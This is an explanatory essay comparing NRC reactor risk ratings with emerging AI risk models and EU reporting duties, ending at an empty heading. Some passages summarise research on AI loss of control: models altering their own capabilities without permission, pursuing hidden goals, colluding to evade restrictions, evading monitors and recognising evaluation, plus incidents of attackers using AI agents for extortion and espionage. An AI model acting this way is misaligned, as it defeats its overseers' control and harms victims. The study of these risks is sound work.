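The Reactor Oversight Process, which began in April 2000, connected these models to inspections. It replaced a system of periodic assessments that critics considered inconsistent, subjective and hard to follow. The NRC's *Reactor Oversight* (2000) reports that the agency first tried the new process at 13 reactors in 1999. The NRC now combines performance indicators reported by licensees, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, with findings from its inspectors. It rates each indicator and finding green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing seriousness.

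According to the NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, an inspector first establishes that there is a performance deficiency, which means that the licensee failed to meet a requirement or standard and could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the cause. A failure that nobody could have prevented is not a deficiency, however dangerous it was.

The inspector then decides whether the deficiency is more than minor. If it is, it becomes a finding, and the inspector answers a set of screening questions about it. Many findings are rated green at this stage without any calculation. The rest go to specialists called senior reactor analysts for a fuller assessment. The licensee can respond to a proposed rating above green, in writing or at a conference, before the NRC makes it final.

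For most findings about reactor equipment, the fuller assessment rests on one calculation:

added risk = (CDF with the fault − CDF without it) × (days the fault lasted ÷ 365)

The last term spreads the increase over a year, so a fault that lasted a month counts a twelfth as much as one that lasted all year. The result determines the colour, which determines how strongly the NRC responds.

| Colour | Added risk of core damage | Response to one finding of this colour |
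|---|---|---|
| Green | Less than one in a million | The licensee corrects the problem under its own programme |
| White | One in a million to one in 100,000 | Inspectors review the licensee's analysis of the cause and its planned corrections |
| Yellow | One in 100,000 to one in 10,000 | Inspectors also investigate independently how far the problem extends |
| Red | More than one in 10,000 | A large team examines the plant's wider programmes and reviews an outside assessment of its safety culture |

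For this step, inspectors at first used a notebook for each plant, with worksheets that set out the main accident sequences and the equipment available to stop them. The plant information in the notebooks came largely from the IPEs, so the NRC was rating licensees' mistakes with the help of studies the licensees had made to find their own weaknesses. When a worksheet was too crude to settle the rating, analysts used SPAR models in a third stage. The NRC later merged the two stages into a single "detailed risk evaluation", which mainly uses SPAR models.

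The NRC still uses licensees' PRAs for routine monitoring. One group of performance indicators measures how far the actual reliability of important systems has departed from a baseline, using assumptions from the licensee's PRA. The NRC uses its own models for the more contentious job of rating a specific failure.

Some colours do not come from a core damage calculation. The colour of an emergency planning finding, for example, usually depends on fixed rules about which function the plant lost. A white finding in emergency planning leads to the same response as a white finding about a pump, but no common measurement shows that they are equally dangerous. The NRC grades some violations by severity level instead of colour, including deliberate ones and failures to give the agency complete and accurate information. A false report may not raise the core damage frequency, but the NRC needs reports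 it can trust to regulate a plant.

### The diesel generator as a finding

The imaginary plant shows how much a rating can depend on one assumption. Suppose inspectors discover that an incorrectly fitted part left one of the two diesels unable to run for 60 days. During that time, the chance of losing both diesels rose from 0.003 to 0.05, which is the chance that the other one would fail. The plant still lost grid power 0.03 times a year on average, and the crew still had a 0.1 chance of failing to restore power in time.

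The second column of results shows the same fault at a plant where the crew fails to restore power only once in 50 attempts.

| Step | Chance of not restoring power: 0.1 | Chance of not restoring power: 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| CDF with both diesels in service | 0.9 in 100,000 a year | 0.18 in 100,000 a year |
| CDF with one diesel unavailable | 15 in 100,000 a year | 3 in 100,000 a year |
| Increase | 14.1 in 100,000 a year | 2.82 in 100,000 a year |
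| Increase × 60/365 | 2.3 in 100,000 | 4.6 in a million |
| Colour | Yellow | White |

The diesel, the mistake and the 60 days are the same in both cases, but the finding is white at the second plant because that plant had a better chance of restoring power. A licensee facing a yellow finding therefore has a strong reason to argue about how quickly its crew could have acted, which is the kind of human performance that PRAs estimate least reliably.

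The rating also depends on how long the fault lasted. Assuming the less favourable chance of restoring power, the fault would be green if it lasted less than about two and a half days and white up to about 26 days. It would be red after about 259 days. Inspectors therefore need to know when the fault began, but there may be no record of that if nobody tested the part for months.

An error in the model doesn't always change a finding's colour, because each of the middle bands covers a factor of ten. Doubling or halving either result in the table would leave its colour unchanged. But if results were spread evenly across a band on a logarithmic scale, doubling them all would move about 30% into the next colour. Agreement within a factor of two is respectable for two models, but a difference that large can still change a good number of ratings.

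The example leaves out most of a real evaluation. It covers one accident sequence, whereas a SPAR model would include every sequence in which the diesel matters. It also ignores common-cause adjustments, such as when the same mechanic has worked on both diesels and an analyst has to consider whether the second has the same fault. Even a one-in-six chance that it did would raise the overall chance of losing both diesels to about 0.21 and change the finding from yellow to red.

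### What the ratings revealed and missed

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the system's first years. Its *Oversight of Nuclear Power Plant Safety Has Improved, but Refinements Are Needed* (2006) counts more than 4,000 findings from 2001 to 2005, about 97% of them green. The other 98 included 86 white findings and 12 yellow or red ones. One green finding concerned a worker who hadn't worn the proper radiation detector. A red one followed the failure of a steam generator tube, which raised the risk of a radioactive release.

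The ratings thus did much of what the NRC wanted by separating a small number of serious findings from thousands of lesser ones. Even so, 79 of the 103 operating plants came under increased oversight during those five years, usually an extra inspection after one or two white findings or indicators. Five plants reached the highest level of oversight at which a plant could still operate.

GAO found the system weaker at giving early warning. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that corrosion had eaten a pineapple-sized cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's oversight had missed it. GAO linked poor plant performance to weaknesses in human performance and in how plants found and corrected their own problems. It recommended closer attention to safety culture, meaning the habits and priorities that determine whether people take safety problems seriously.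 Some in the industry objected that this would bring back the subjectivity the NRC had tried to remove.

A SPAR model can show how much a broken pump adds to risk, but it doesn't represent management's tolerance of broken pumps. If inspectors rate ten small lapses separately, all ten can be green even though they have the same cause. The NRC partly dealt with this by tracking common causes across findings and responding more strongly when several white findings accumulated.

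The NRC's staff calculated in 2026 that the annual number of accident precursors had fallen by about 60% over 25 years. The average annual number of findings above green has been about 70% lower since 2015 than it was from 2000 to 2014. Part of that second decline came from revised security thresholds, and the staff attributed much of the rest to plant modifications that made any given failure less dangerous. In the example of the imaginary diesel, a better chance of restoring power turned the same mistake from yellow to white. Because the colours measure how much mistakes mattered, a fall in the number of findings above green doesn't by itself show that licensees made fewer mistakes.

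### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress directed the NRC to look for ways to make its oversight more efficient. In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 also directed the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens. The agency began in July 2025 by telling inspectors to aim for the minimum number of checks under each procedure instead of the usual average. Larger changes followed in 2026.

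The Commission first changed the consequences of white findings. Under the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), issued on 26 January, a white finding that the licensee identified itself no longer counts towards the plant's oversight level, although inspectors still follow it up. If the imaginary plant's own staff had found the faulty diesel part, this exception would cover the white version of that finding. The change rewards licensees for looking for faults, but it also means two plants with the same added risk can receive different levels of oversight.

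The same decision stopped several white findings from adding up to the next level of oversight. Previously, two white findings in the same area of safety could have the same effect as one yellow finding. This was often too severe if judged only by added risk, since two findings just above the white threshold together add only about a fifth of the risk needed for a yellow. The better argument for the old rule was that repeated lapses may point to a failing organisation, which the risk calculation doesn't account for.

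On 25 March the Commission approved a reduction in routine inspections. Together with earlier changes and proposed cuts to security inspections, it lowers planned inspection hours at a typical two-reactor site by 38%, from about 2,018 a year to 1,245. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) says each plant will keep at least two resident inspectors. To justify the cut, the staff pointed to the decline in precursors and serious findings, and to unplanned shutdowns, which since 2020 have run at about half their early rate. The shutdown figures are the most independent of these measures because they don't depend on how hard inspectors look or on what a risk model contains.

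The Commission also raised the threshold for recording a finding. Inspectors had been asking questions such as whether a deficiency could reasonably be seen as a precursor to a significant event, and their answers differed. The number of green findings varied widely between the NRC's regional offices, and the gap peaked in 2013. Training in 2015 narrowed it, but the staff still considered the questions too subjective. The staff thought findings above green were more consistent because they had risk-based thresholds and closer review.

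Under the new approach, a deficiency generally must have had some actual impact to count as more than minor. Examples include an unplanned shutdown or a safety pump that could not have worked when needed. A problem that might have made the plant less reliable in future is minor, and so is a loss of safety margin that leaves equipment operable. The imaginary diesel would still count as more than minor, since it could not run. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the revised guidance took effect on 18 May and does not change how the NRC screens findings above green. Some of the new tests are time limits. For example, a deficiency that degrades equipment designed to protect against earthquakes, floods or severe weather for more than a day but less than 14 days now screens as green.

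Clearer tests should reduce arguments over trivial matters, and licensees must still correct minor violations. But a test of actual impact fits poorly with a system built on estimates of what could have happened. It also removes from the public record some of the small lapses that might show a plant getting worse, and spotting such decline was already the system's weak point in GAO's review. The NRC's staff acknowledged the risks of missing hidden faults, detecting early signs of declining safety later, and losing public confidence as the number of documented findings falls. At least one staff member formally disagreed with the new screening process, in a document the agency has not published.

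In a letter of 18 September 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the combined effect of its reforms on safety and independent oversight, and asked it to justify each change. The NRC's staff plan to finish their own review of the new inspection programme's effectiveness by December 2028.

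## What an AI risk model contains and what has been built

Rating a broken AI safeguard the way the NRC rates a broken diesel generator would require a risk model that includes the safeguard, the people trying to get past it, and the harm they could then do. Since April 2025, researchers have published several methods for building such models, and one team has produced estimates for nine kinds of cyberattack. That team advises against using its exact figures for decisions.

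*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modeling into two tasks. Scenario building sets out the steps that lead from a source of danger to actual harm, much as an event tree does for a nuclear plant. Risk estimation then gives the likelihood of each scenario and the size of the harm. The paper treats the test scores that AI developers publish as inputs to risk modeling, not as its result. A high score on a hacking test shows that an AI system can do certain tasks, but the risk also depends on how many criminals would use it, whom they would attack and how well the victims defend themselves.

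Developers' own safety policies mostly address only the capabilities of AI systems. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the levels of hacking ability at which companies say an AI system needs stronger protection. Many of these thresholds rely on undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant". A few contain numbers. For example, the company Magic refers to a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks, and OpenAI once proposed a doubling of productivity on hacking tasks but later dropped it. Even a clear capability threshold does not estimate how much harm would follow.

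### Risk in broad bands

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts PRA most directly. Its procedure begins with a structured list of features that an AI system might have, in four groups: capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (the tools and access available to the system) and the parts of society it could affect. For each feature, an assessor asks how it could lead to harm, alone or combined with others. This should reveal hazards that an assessor would miss by starting from commonly discussed scenarios.

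The assessor then traces each pathway forwards from the feature to the harm, and backwards from the harm to the features that would make it possible. For each pathway, the assessor estimates severity and likelihood using reference scales, and writes down the evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands because they think precise probabilities are out of reach for events with little or no history. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the scheme as a ten-level matrix. Severity runs from marginal to globally catastrophic, and each level of likelihood covers a range of odds. The likelihood is the product of three terms:

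P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

Multiplying the invented values 0.9, 0.05 and 0.02 gives 0.0009, which an assessor might record as a likelihood between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000.

The method is broad, but Murray and colleagues warn that it could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Broad bands are also poorly suited to rating findings. If a fault raised a probability from 0.0002 to 0.0008, the risk would be four times as high but still in the same band, so the report card would not change.

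### From test scores to probabilities

Murray and colleagues, who work at the research organisation SaferAI, developed a method that produces numerical estimates. For deliberate misuse, it rests on one equation:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The work has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. The team's lists for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so it models only a small, representative set.
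2. Break each scenario into the terms of the equation, and break the probability of success into the stages of an attack.
3. Estimate each term for a world in which attackers have no useful AI, drawing on statistics, past cases and expert review.
4. Choose tests whose results indicate how much an AI system could help at each stage.
5. Ask experts how each term would change if attackers had an AI system with a given test result.
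6. Combine the answers by simulation into a range for the annual harm.

The fifth step uses expert estimates in place of the failure data that a plant modeller would have. Experts see about five test tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they assume that the AI system can do it and everything easier, but usually fails at anything harder. They estimate, for example, the chance that a criminal group with this system could develop a particular type of malware. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts discuss their answers and then estimate again.

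The simulation draws one value from the range for each term, multiplies the values and repeats the process many times. This produces a distribution of possible annual losses, which analysts can use to estimate the chance that damage would exceed a given sum.

The team also ran a small test of its expert review. It falsified three of the 12 probabilities in a model before sending the model to a cybersecurity specialist, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved one reviewer and deliberately wrong numbers. A reviewer who shares the modellers' mistaken beliefs would have no reason to object to numbers based on them.

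Some people doubt that so many small estimates improve the answer. In the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post proposing this kind of model, one commenter guessed that researchers would do better to ask experts directly for the annual risk. Murray and colleagues partly agree, because an expert who judges a whole stage of an attack may allow for routes that a detailed breakdown leaves out. But a single overall figure can't show what changes when one safeguard breaks, so a regulator rating findings needs at least some of the detail.

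### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The table shows how the expected annual loss changed when attackers had the best AI systems of October 2025 instead of no useful AI.

| Attack | Attacker | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | A lone amateur | Rises, by the largest factor of the nine |
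| Data theft with purchased passwords | One to three people | Rises |
| Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | One to three people | Rises |
| Flooding a company's service with traffic | About ten professionals | Rises |
| Ransomware against a small or medium-sized business | About ten professionals | Rises |
| Ransomware against a large company | About ten professionals | Falls |
| Sabotage of a smaller infrastructure operator | A leading cyber-capable institution | Rises |
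| Sabotage of a larger infrastructure operator | A leading cyber-capable institution | Rises |
| Espionage | One of the most capable states | Falls |

The team measured AI ability with two tests. Cybench has 40 security puzzles, and the best system at the time could solve 55% of them. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities, and the best score was 12.5%. When the team assumed an AI system that could do every task, the estimated losses rose well above the October 2025 level. The increases came from different terms in the equation depending on the scenario. In some scenarios AI brought in more attackers, and in others it made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

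Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware against a small or medium-sized business. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make about 50 estimates, twice. For the other scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model, answer as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds.

The scenario that both groups estimated gives some idea of how far to trust the simulated experts. On average, their probabilities were within 6% of the human ones, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences accumulated, so the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten, the width of an NRC rating band. The human estimates are not a reliable benchmark either. One expert gave a value three times lower than the no-AI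 baseline, apparently without noticing, and a few very high possibilities pulled the human average above more than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes.

The two decreases in the table are especially doubtful. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time would hinder highly skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which alone can lower an average. For quantities, the team calculated the mean as (a + 4m + b) / 6, where m is the best guess and a and b are the ends of the fitted range. Suppose the baseline has a best guess of 10 and a range from 4 to 100, which gives a mean of 24. If an estimator thinks AI helps the attacker and raises the best guess to 12, but narrows the range to between 8 and 16, the mean drops to 12 and the calculated risk halves.

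The plant studies of the 1990s differed at least as widely on operator errors, yet licensees still used them to find cheap repairs. Murray and colleagues likewise recommend using their results to set priorities. Rating a finding is harder, partly because their models contain no safeguard that an analyst could mark as broken. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI system, on the grounds that determined people can currently get around most safeguards. They suggest adding a safeguard as an extra factor, the probability that an attacker gains access to the dangerous capability.

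### Updating an estimate as evidence arrives

Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to judge whether a risk has crossed a threshold. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows from each quantity to those it affects. Analysts give each quantity probabilities that depend on the quantities feeding into it. When new evidence changes one of them, a computer recalculates the rest. Murray and colleagues also use these networks, but mainly to multiply the probabilities of the stages of a single attack.

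Here is an invented example. Analysts think there is a 20% chance that an AI system writes phishing messages as well as an expert. They estimate that an attack succeeds 30% of the time with expert-level messages and 5% of the time with weaker ones, so the overall probability of success is 10%. The AI system then passes a test that an expert-level system would pass 80% of the time and a weaker one 20% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the new chance that it is expert-level:

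(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5

The probability that an attack succeeds rises to 17.5%. If the regulator's limit were 15%, this evidence would have taken the estimate over it.

Expert opinion and field data can go into the same calculation. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a sample of a certain size. An estimate of 20%, treated as a sample of ten, would count as two successes in ten attempts. If real data then showed 12 successes in 30 attempts, the combined figure would be 14 in 40, or 35%. The expert's estimate would affect the result less as more data came in.

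A network can also include safeguards, so an analyst could set one to "failed" and recalculate, as the NRC does with a SPAR model. That makes the approach promising for rating findings. But it is at an earlier stage than the SaferAI work. Jackson and colleagues illustrate it with AI-assisted phishing and do not propose a definitive threshold. Large networks also need many estimates. A quantity that depends on ten others, each with two possible states, needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't easily represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

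### Loss of control

Models of misuse can start from crimes that people already commit, but models of loss of control have no such starting point. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system departs from its authorised limits and its human operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. The report proposes a technique from intelligence work, in which analysts agree on warning signs in advance and watch for them. This could give earlier notice of trouble, but it does not provide a probability of losing control.

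Other researchers have used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering that treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, which commands they can give and what information they receive. They then look for ways a missing, wrong or late command could cause harm. For instance, a person who can shut down an AI agent offers little protection if the agent's activity reports arrive an hour late. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses the method to identify causes of loss of control, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies it with related techniques.

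Like the seismic margin studies of the 1990s, STPA can expose a weak point without an estimate of how often it would fail. That is useful where there are no data, but it also means STPA can't produce the estimate of added risk that an NRC-style rating depends on.

Some researchers have attempted quantitative models. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* models a race between AI systems and the people overseeing them. More capable AI is better at evading monitors but also better at building them, if it cooperates. If oversight falls behind, people lose the tools they were using to keep up. A standard Bayesian network can't contain this kind of loop.

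*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes an experiment testing whether a score can predict failures. Researchers placed 13 AI models in contained scenarios of four kinds: changing their own capabilities without permission, undermining other AI agents, pursuing hidden goals, and joining with other systems to get around restrictions. They ran five scenarios of each kind, which gave 65 pairs of scores and failure rates per kind. The experiment provides data on observed failures, which most work on loss of control lacks. But the 65 pairs are not independent observations, because they come from only 13 models, and someone still has to estimate how often a failure in containment would lead to harm outside it.

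Experts agree too little to fill that gap. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) describes a survey in which participants ranked five scenarios by how much each added to the risk. Nearly every scenario received each possible rank, from most to least risky, from at least one participant. A few unusual answers could produce that pattern, and the rankings roughly followed how persuasive participants expected AI to be. Still, a regulator would struggle to defend a rating that depended on which experts it had asked.

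### A broken safeguard as a finding

Misuse is therefore the better case for a worked example, which uses invented numbers here. Suppose people make 200 serious attempts a year to misuse an AI system for a particular kind of attack. A safeguard lets 2% of them through, and 1% of those end in serious harm. An auditor then discovers that a fault let 20% of attempts through for 30 days.

| Step | Safeguard working | Safeguard faulty |
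|---|---|---|
| Serious misuse attempts | 200 a year | 200 a year |
| Share that gets past the safeguard | 2% | 20% |
| Attempts that get past it | 4 a year | 40 a year |
| Share of those that ends in serious harm | 1% | 1% |
| Expected harmful events | 0.04 a year | 0.4 a year |

The fault raised the expected rate by 0.36 events a year. It lasted 30 days, so it added 0.36 × 30/365, or about 0.03 expected events. The NRC makes the same calculation for a diesel generator.

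The developer could measure the second row by testing the safeguard, and might estimate the first from its own records. The fourth row is much harder to estimate because it covers everything that happens after the attacker leaves the developer's view. If the true share could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the added risk could range from 0.003 to 0.3 events, a hundredfold difference. With tenfold rating bands like the NRC's, the same fault could fall into any of three bands.

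The unknown share multiplies both results, so subtracting one from the other does not remove this uncertainty. The share does cancel out when a regulator compares two faults on the same pathway. Suppose a second fault let through 5% of attempts for 100 days, an extra 3%. The first fault let through an extra 18% for 30 days, so it was 1.8 times as serious, whatever share ends in harm. A regulator could rank the two with some confidence while having little idea which band either belonged in. It could not rank a cyber fault against a biological one this way, because the unknown shares would be different.

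### Why a plant is easier to model

Plant modellers have counts of how often pumps and valves fail. The equivalent for AI would be the failure rates of safeguards, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the evidence on how well such controls work as "severely limited". Data on attackers are uneven. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that experts on cyberattacks can consult decades of incident records, whereas experts on biological weapons must reason about attacks that have not occurred. The cyber records are also incomplete, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often do not disclose attacks.

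The parts are also harder to define. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that, unlike a power system, modern AI systems do not divide into components with their own failure rates, because developers train them instead of designing each part. They compare the task to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. Plant models also have gaps, such as the hidden design errors that the early studies generally left out. The steps of a cyberattack are well documented, and the SaferAI team took the stages in its model from ATT&CK, an established catalogue with 14 categories of attacker activity. The parts are hardest to define for loss of control, which has no such catalogue.

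Dependence between failures is a familiar problem in nuclear plants, where one cause can disable two diesel generators. In AI it affects nearly every step of an attack, because an AI system that is good at one step is likely to be good at the others. Suppose an attack has five steps, and analysts think an AI system is equally likely to be strong, with a 50% chance of success at each step, or weak, with a 10% chance. The average chance per step is 30%, and multiplying five of those averages together gives an overall probability of about 0.24%. Calculating the overall probability separately for the strong and weak cases, then averaging the two results, gives about 1.6%, more than six times as high.

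The SaferAI team reduces this error by making each estimate depend on a test score and on success at the previous step, but this does not capture every link. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop of 22 experts, shows how quickly the possible links multiply. Five quantities have ten pairs that might be related, and ten quantities have 45. Estimating every link could add more uncertainty than it removes, which is an argument for keeping AI risk models small.

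The chance that an attempt causes harm once it gets past the safeguard probably also depends on whether the safeguard is working, because people who get past a working one are likely to be more skilled than average, while a faulty one also lets through less skilled people. If 0.2% of the additional attempts ended in harm, rather than 1%, the fault would have added about 0.006 expected events rather than 0.03.

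News of a broken safeguard can also attract people who want to exploit it, whereas a broken diesel generator at a plant doesn't make an earthquake more likely. If attempts rose to ten times their usual rate during the 30 days, the fault would add about 0.33 expected events. Unlike a generator, an AI system may also react to being tested. Workshop participants worried about systems that recognise when they are under evaluation, which would make test results a poor guide to ordinary behaviour.

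Finally, AI systems change much faster than plants. In May 2024 GPT-4o could solve 12.5% of Cybench tasks, and by October 2025 the best score was 55%. Attackers also change their methods. The SaferAI team cites Cl0p, a ransomware group once known for both encrypting and stealing its victims' data, which now increasingly only steals it. A plant model from 2012 that omits some backup equipment still describes most of the plant correctly, while an AI risk model from that year would describe no system or attack method now in use.

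### What precursors could add

The NRC learns about rare accidents by studying near-accidents, and some AI incidents could serve the same purpose. Jackson and colleagues describe two that Anthropic reported in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in about a month. In the other, AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group. An analyst studying these incidents as near-accidents would ask which safeguards the attackers got past, how many similar attempts failed, and what else would have had to go wrong for the harm to be far greater.

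Such records could narrow the range in the safeguard example. Suppose the uncertain 1% is the probability that an attacker obtains a workable plan multiplied by the probability that the attacker then carries it out. If each probability is between about 3% and 30%, the product is between about 0.1% and 10%. A developer that followed up enough cases to measure the first probability accurately would cut this hundredfold range to a tenfold one without anyone having to observe the final harm, though the fault could still fall into either of two bands.

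Existing incident databases can't supply these measurements. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a count of incidents doesn't measure risk unless analysts also know how widely people use the systems and what share of incidents gets reported. Twenty reports could represent 20 incidents or 2,000. Voluntary reports in aviation also have this problem. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), NASA warns that data from its reporting system for near misses and other safety problems can't show how often these problems occur overall or establish a stable trend.

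Incident reports can improve the structure of a risk model even without reliable totals. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes how a researcher used language models to suggest causes from incident reports and arranged those causes in fault trees. A tree built this way might reveal a missing branch, but it wouldn't show how often that branch occurs.

### Checking and updating the models

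No one can check an AI risk model's estimate of catastrophes against a historical record, because none have happened. Core damage is also too rare to provide a good test of a nuclear plant's risk model, but engineers can test most of the plant's components and compare the results with the model's inputs. Many of the inputs to an AI risk model, by contrast, are expert estimates.

Participants in the workshop therefore discussed checking one part of a risk model at a time. In an uplift study, researchers measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with an AI system's help, and they can compare the result with the figure in the risk model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one such study. Novices had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either the new AI model Beam or an existing one, Kimi K3, without knowing which they had. The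 developer concluded that neither gave novices material help, but acknowledged that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier. A trial like this could miss a modest effect. It also compared one AI system with another, a practice Jackson and colleagues criticise because each release can look acceptable beside the last while total risk keeps growing.

Analysts can also vary an uncertain input to see whether the conclusion changes, or compare several models built on different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of a loss but the same safeguard prevents most of it in each, a developer has good reason to strengthen that safeguard first. Agreement between models is weaker evidence when the same experts or the same AI system supplied their estimates. Jackson and colleagues note a circularity in using AI systems to estimate the risks of AI systems.

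Researchers can model only some of the ways an AI system could cause harm, so participants in the workshop suggested that many current methods give a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can justify fixing a problem, but it can't show that a system is safe. A finding may also get a low rating only because the model leaves out a way the problem could lead to harm. Similarly, a nuclear plant model that leaves out accidents during shutdown could understate the importance of a fault that matters mainly during shutdown.

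Most participants thought that events should prompt updates, as well as a fixed schedule. The owner of an AI risk model would revisit it after the release of a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack, an important test result or the failure of a central assumption. To do this, the owner needs a record of the assumptions behind each number. For example, if an estimate assumes that attackers need expert help at one stage, analysts should revisit it after a single well-documented case of a novice completing that stage alone.

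With the SaferAI method, once experts have linked test results to probabilities, an analyst can use a new AI system's score to update the risk estimate without consulting the experts again. This works only while the test can distinguish between systems. After a system has solved every task, a more capable successor gets the same score and therefore the same estimated risk, so the experts have to start again with a harder test.

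## What AI developers must already analyse and report

European law comes closest to requiring an AI risk model. Developers that follow the EU's Code of Practice must trace paths to serious harm and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, though they can give both estimates in words. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and to summarise the results, but let them choose the method.

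### The European duty

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act sets out the underlying duties. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, it has applied since 2 August 2025 to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must test their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

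Article 55 doesn't mention a risk model or a probability. A provider can show that it complies by following an approved code of practice or by persuading the European Commission that another approach is adequate. Nuclear licensees had a similar choice of method in 1988.

Most of the relevant companies have signed the Code. Its safety chapter, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is much more specific than the Act. A signatory must always consider four risks:

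- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

For each risk, the developer writes scenarios, gathers outside information, tests the AI model and carries out "systemic risk modelling" under Measure 3.3. The Code defines this modelling as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" by which the risk could materialise. Touzet and colleagues would call that scenario building. The developer separately estimates the probability and severity of harm under Measure 3.4. The estimate can be a single word such as "moderate", a pair such as "unlikely" and "high", or a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros.

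Both measures require methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", but the Code names none. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond the best practice that developers accept. Jan and Charbel's *A call for better risk modelling* argues that this gives outsiders a chance to raise the standard by publishing better methods, and that the SaferAI team's numerical models of cyberattacks should make a one-word estimate of cyber risk harder to defend.

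A developer could reply that the Code gives one-word scores as an acceptable example and that numerical methods are still immature. That reply is fairly strong today, especially for loss of control, but it will weaken if the methods improve. The developer must also record why it chose a method and explain the choice if asked by the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these AI models.

The estimate may have little effect on whether the developer releases the AI model, because the developer could still base that decision mainly on test scores. Under Measure 4.1, developers sort risks into tiers defined by what the AI model can do, and adding risk estimates is optional. They must also allow a safety margin for errors such as tests that fail to reveal an ability.

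### What the AI Office receives

A developer must normally give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it releases an AI model. The report contains the results of the risk modelling, the risk estimates, the test results with at least five random samples from each relevant test, and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk. The developer must also list the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, so the AI Office knows in advance what should prompt a new assessment.

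The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public may get a summary with sensitive material removed. Developers keep more detailed documentation for at least ten years, much as nuclear licensees kept the second tier of their studies. The required documents describe the AI model, its tests and its safeguards, but they don't expressly include the calculations behind a risk estimate.

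AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) says the Code turns the Act's general requirements into "concrete standards". The standards are more concrete for reporting than for risk modelling. Under the Code, outside evaluators normally test the AI model, and a developer that uses none must justify using none. But the Code does not require anyone outside the company to review its risk scenarios or estimates, whereas peer reviewers check both in a nuclear plant's PRA.

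The Code is stricter about updates than American nuclear rules. Developers must update the report for their most capable AI models at least every six months, whereas holders of combined nuclear licences have four years between required upgrades. The six-month deadline doesn't apply if the AI model hasn't changed or if a more capable one will replace it within a month. Developers must also update the report when something materially undermines the reasons for accepting the risk. A near miss involving a similar AI model, even another company's, can be enough.

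Another exception covers an AI model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor differences, and the developer must foresee no materially different harm scenarios. An AI model released before the Code's publication can serve as the reference even if nobody has estimated its risk, because it need not have gone through the Code's assessment. The developer must still know enough about it and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

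### Enforcement since August 2026

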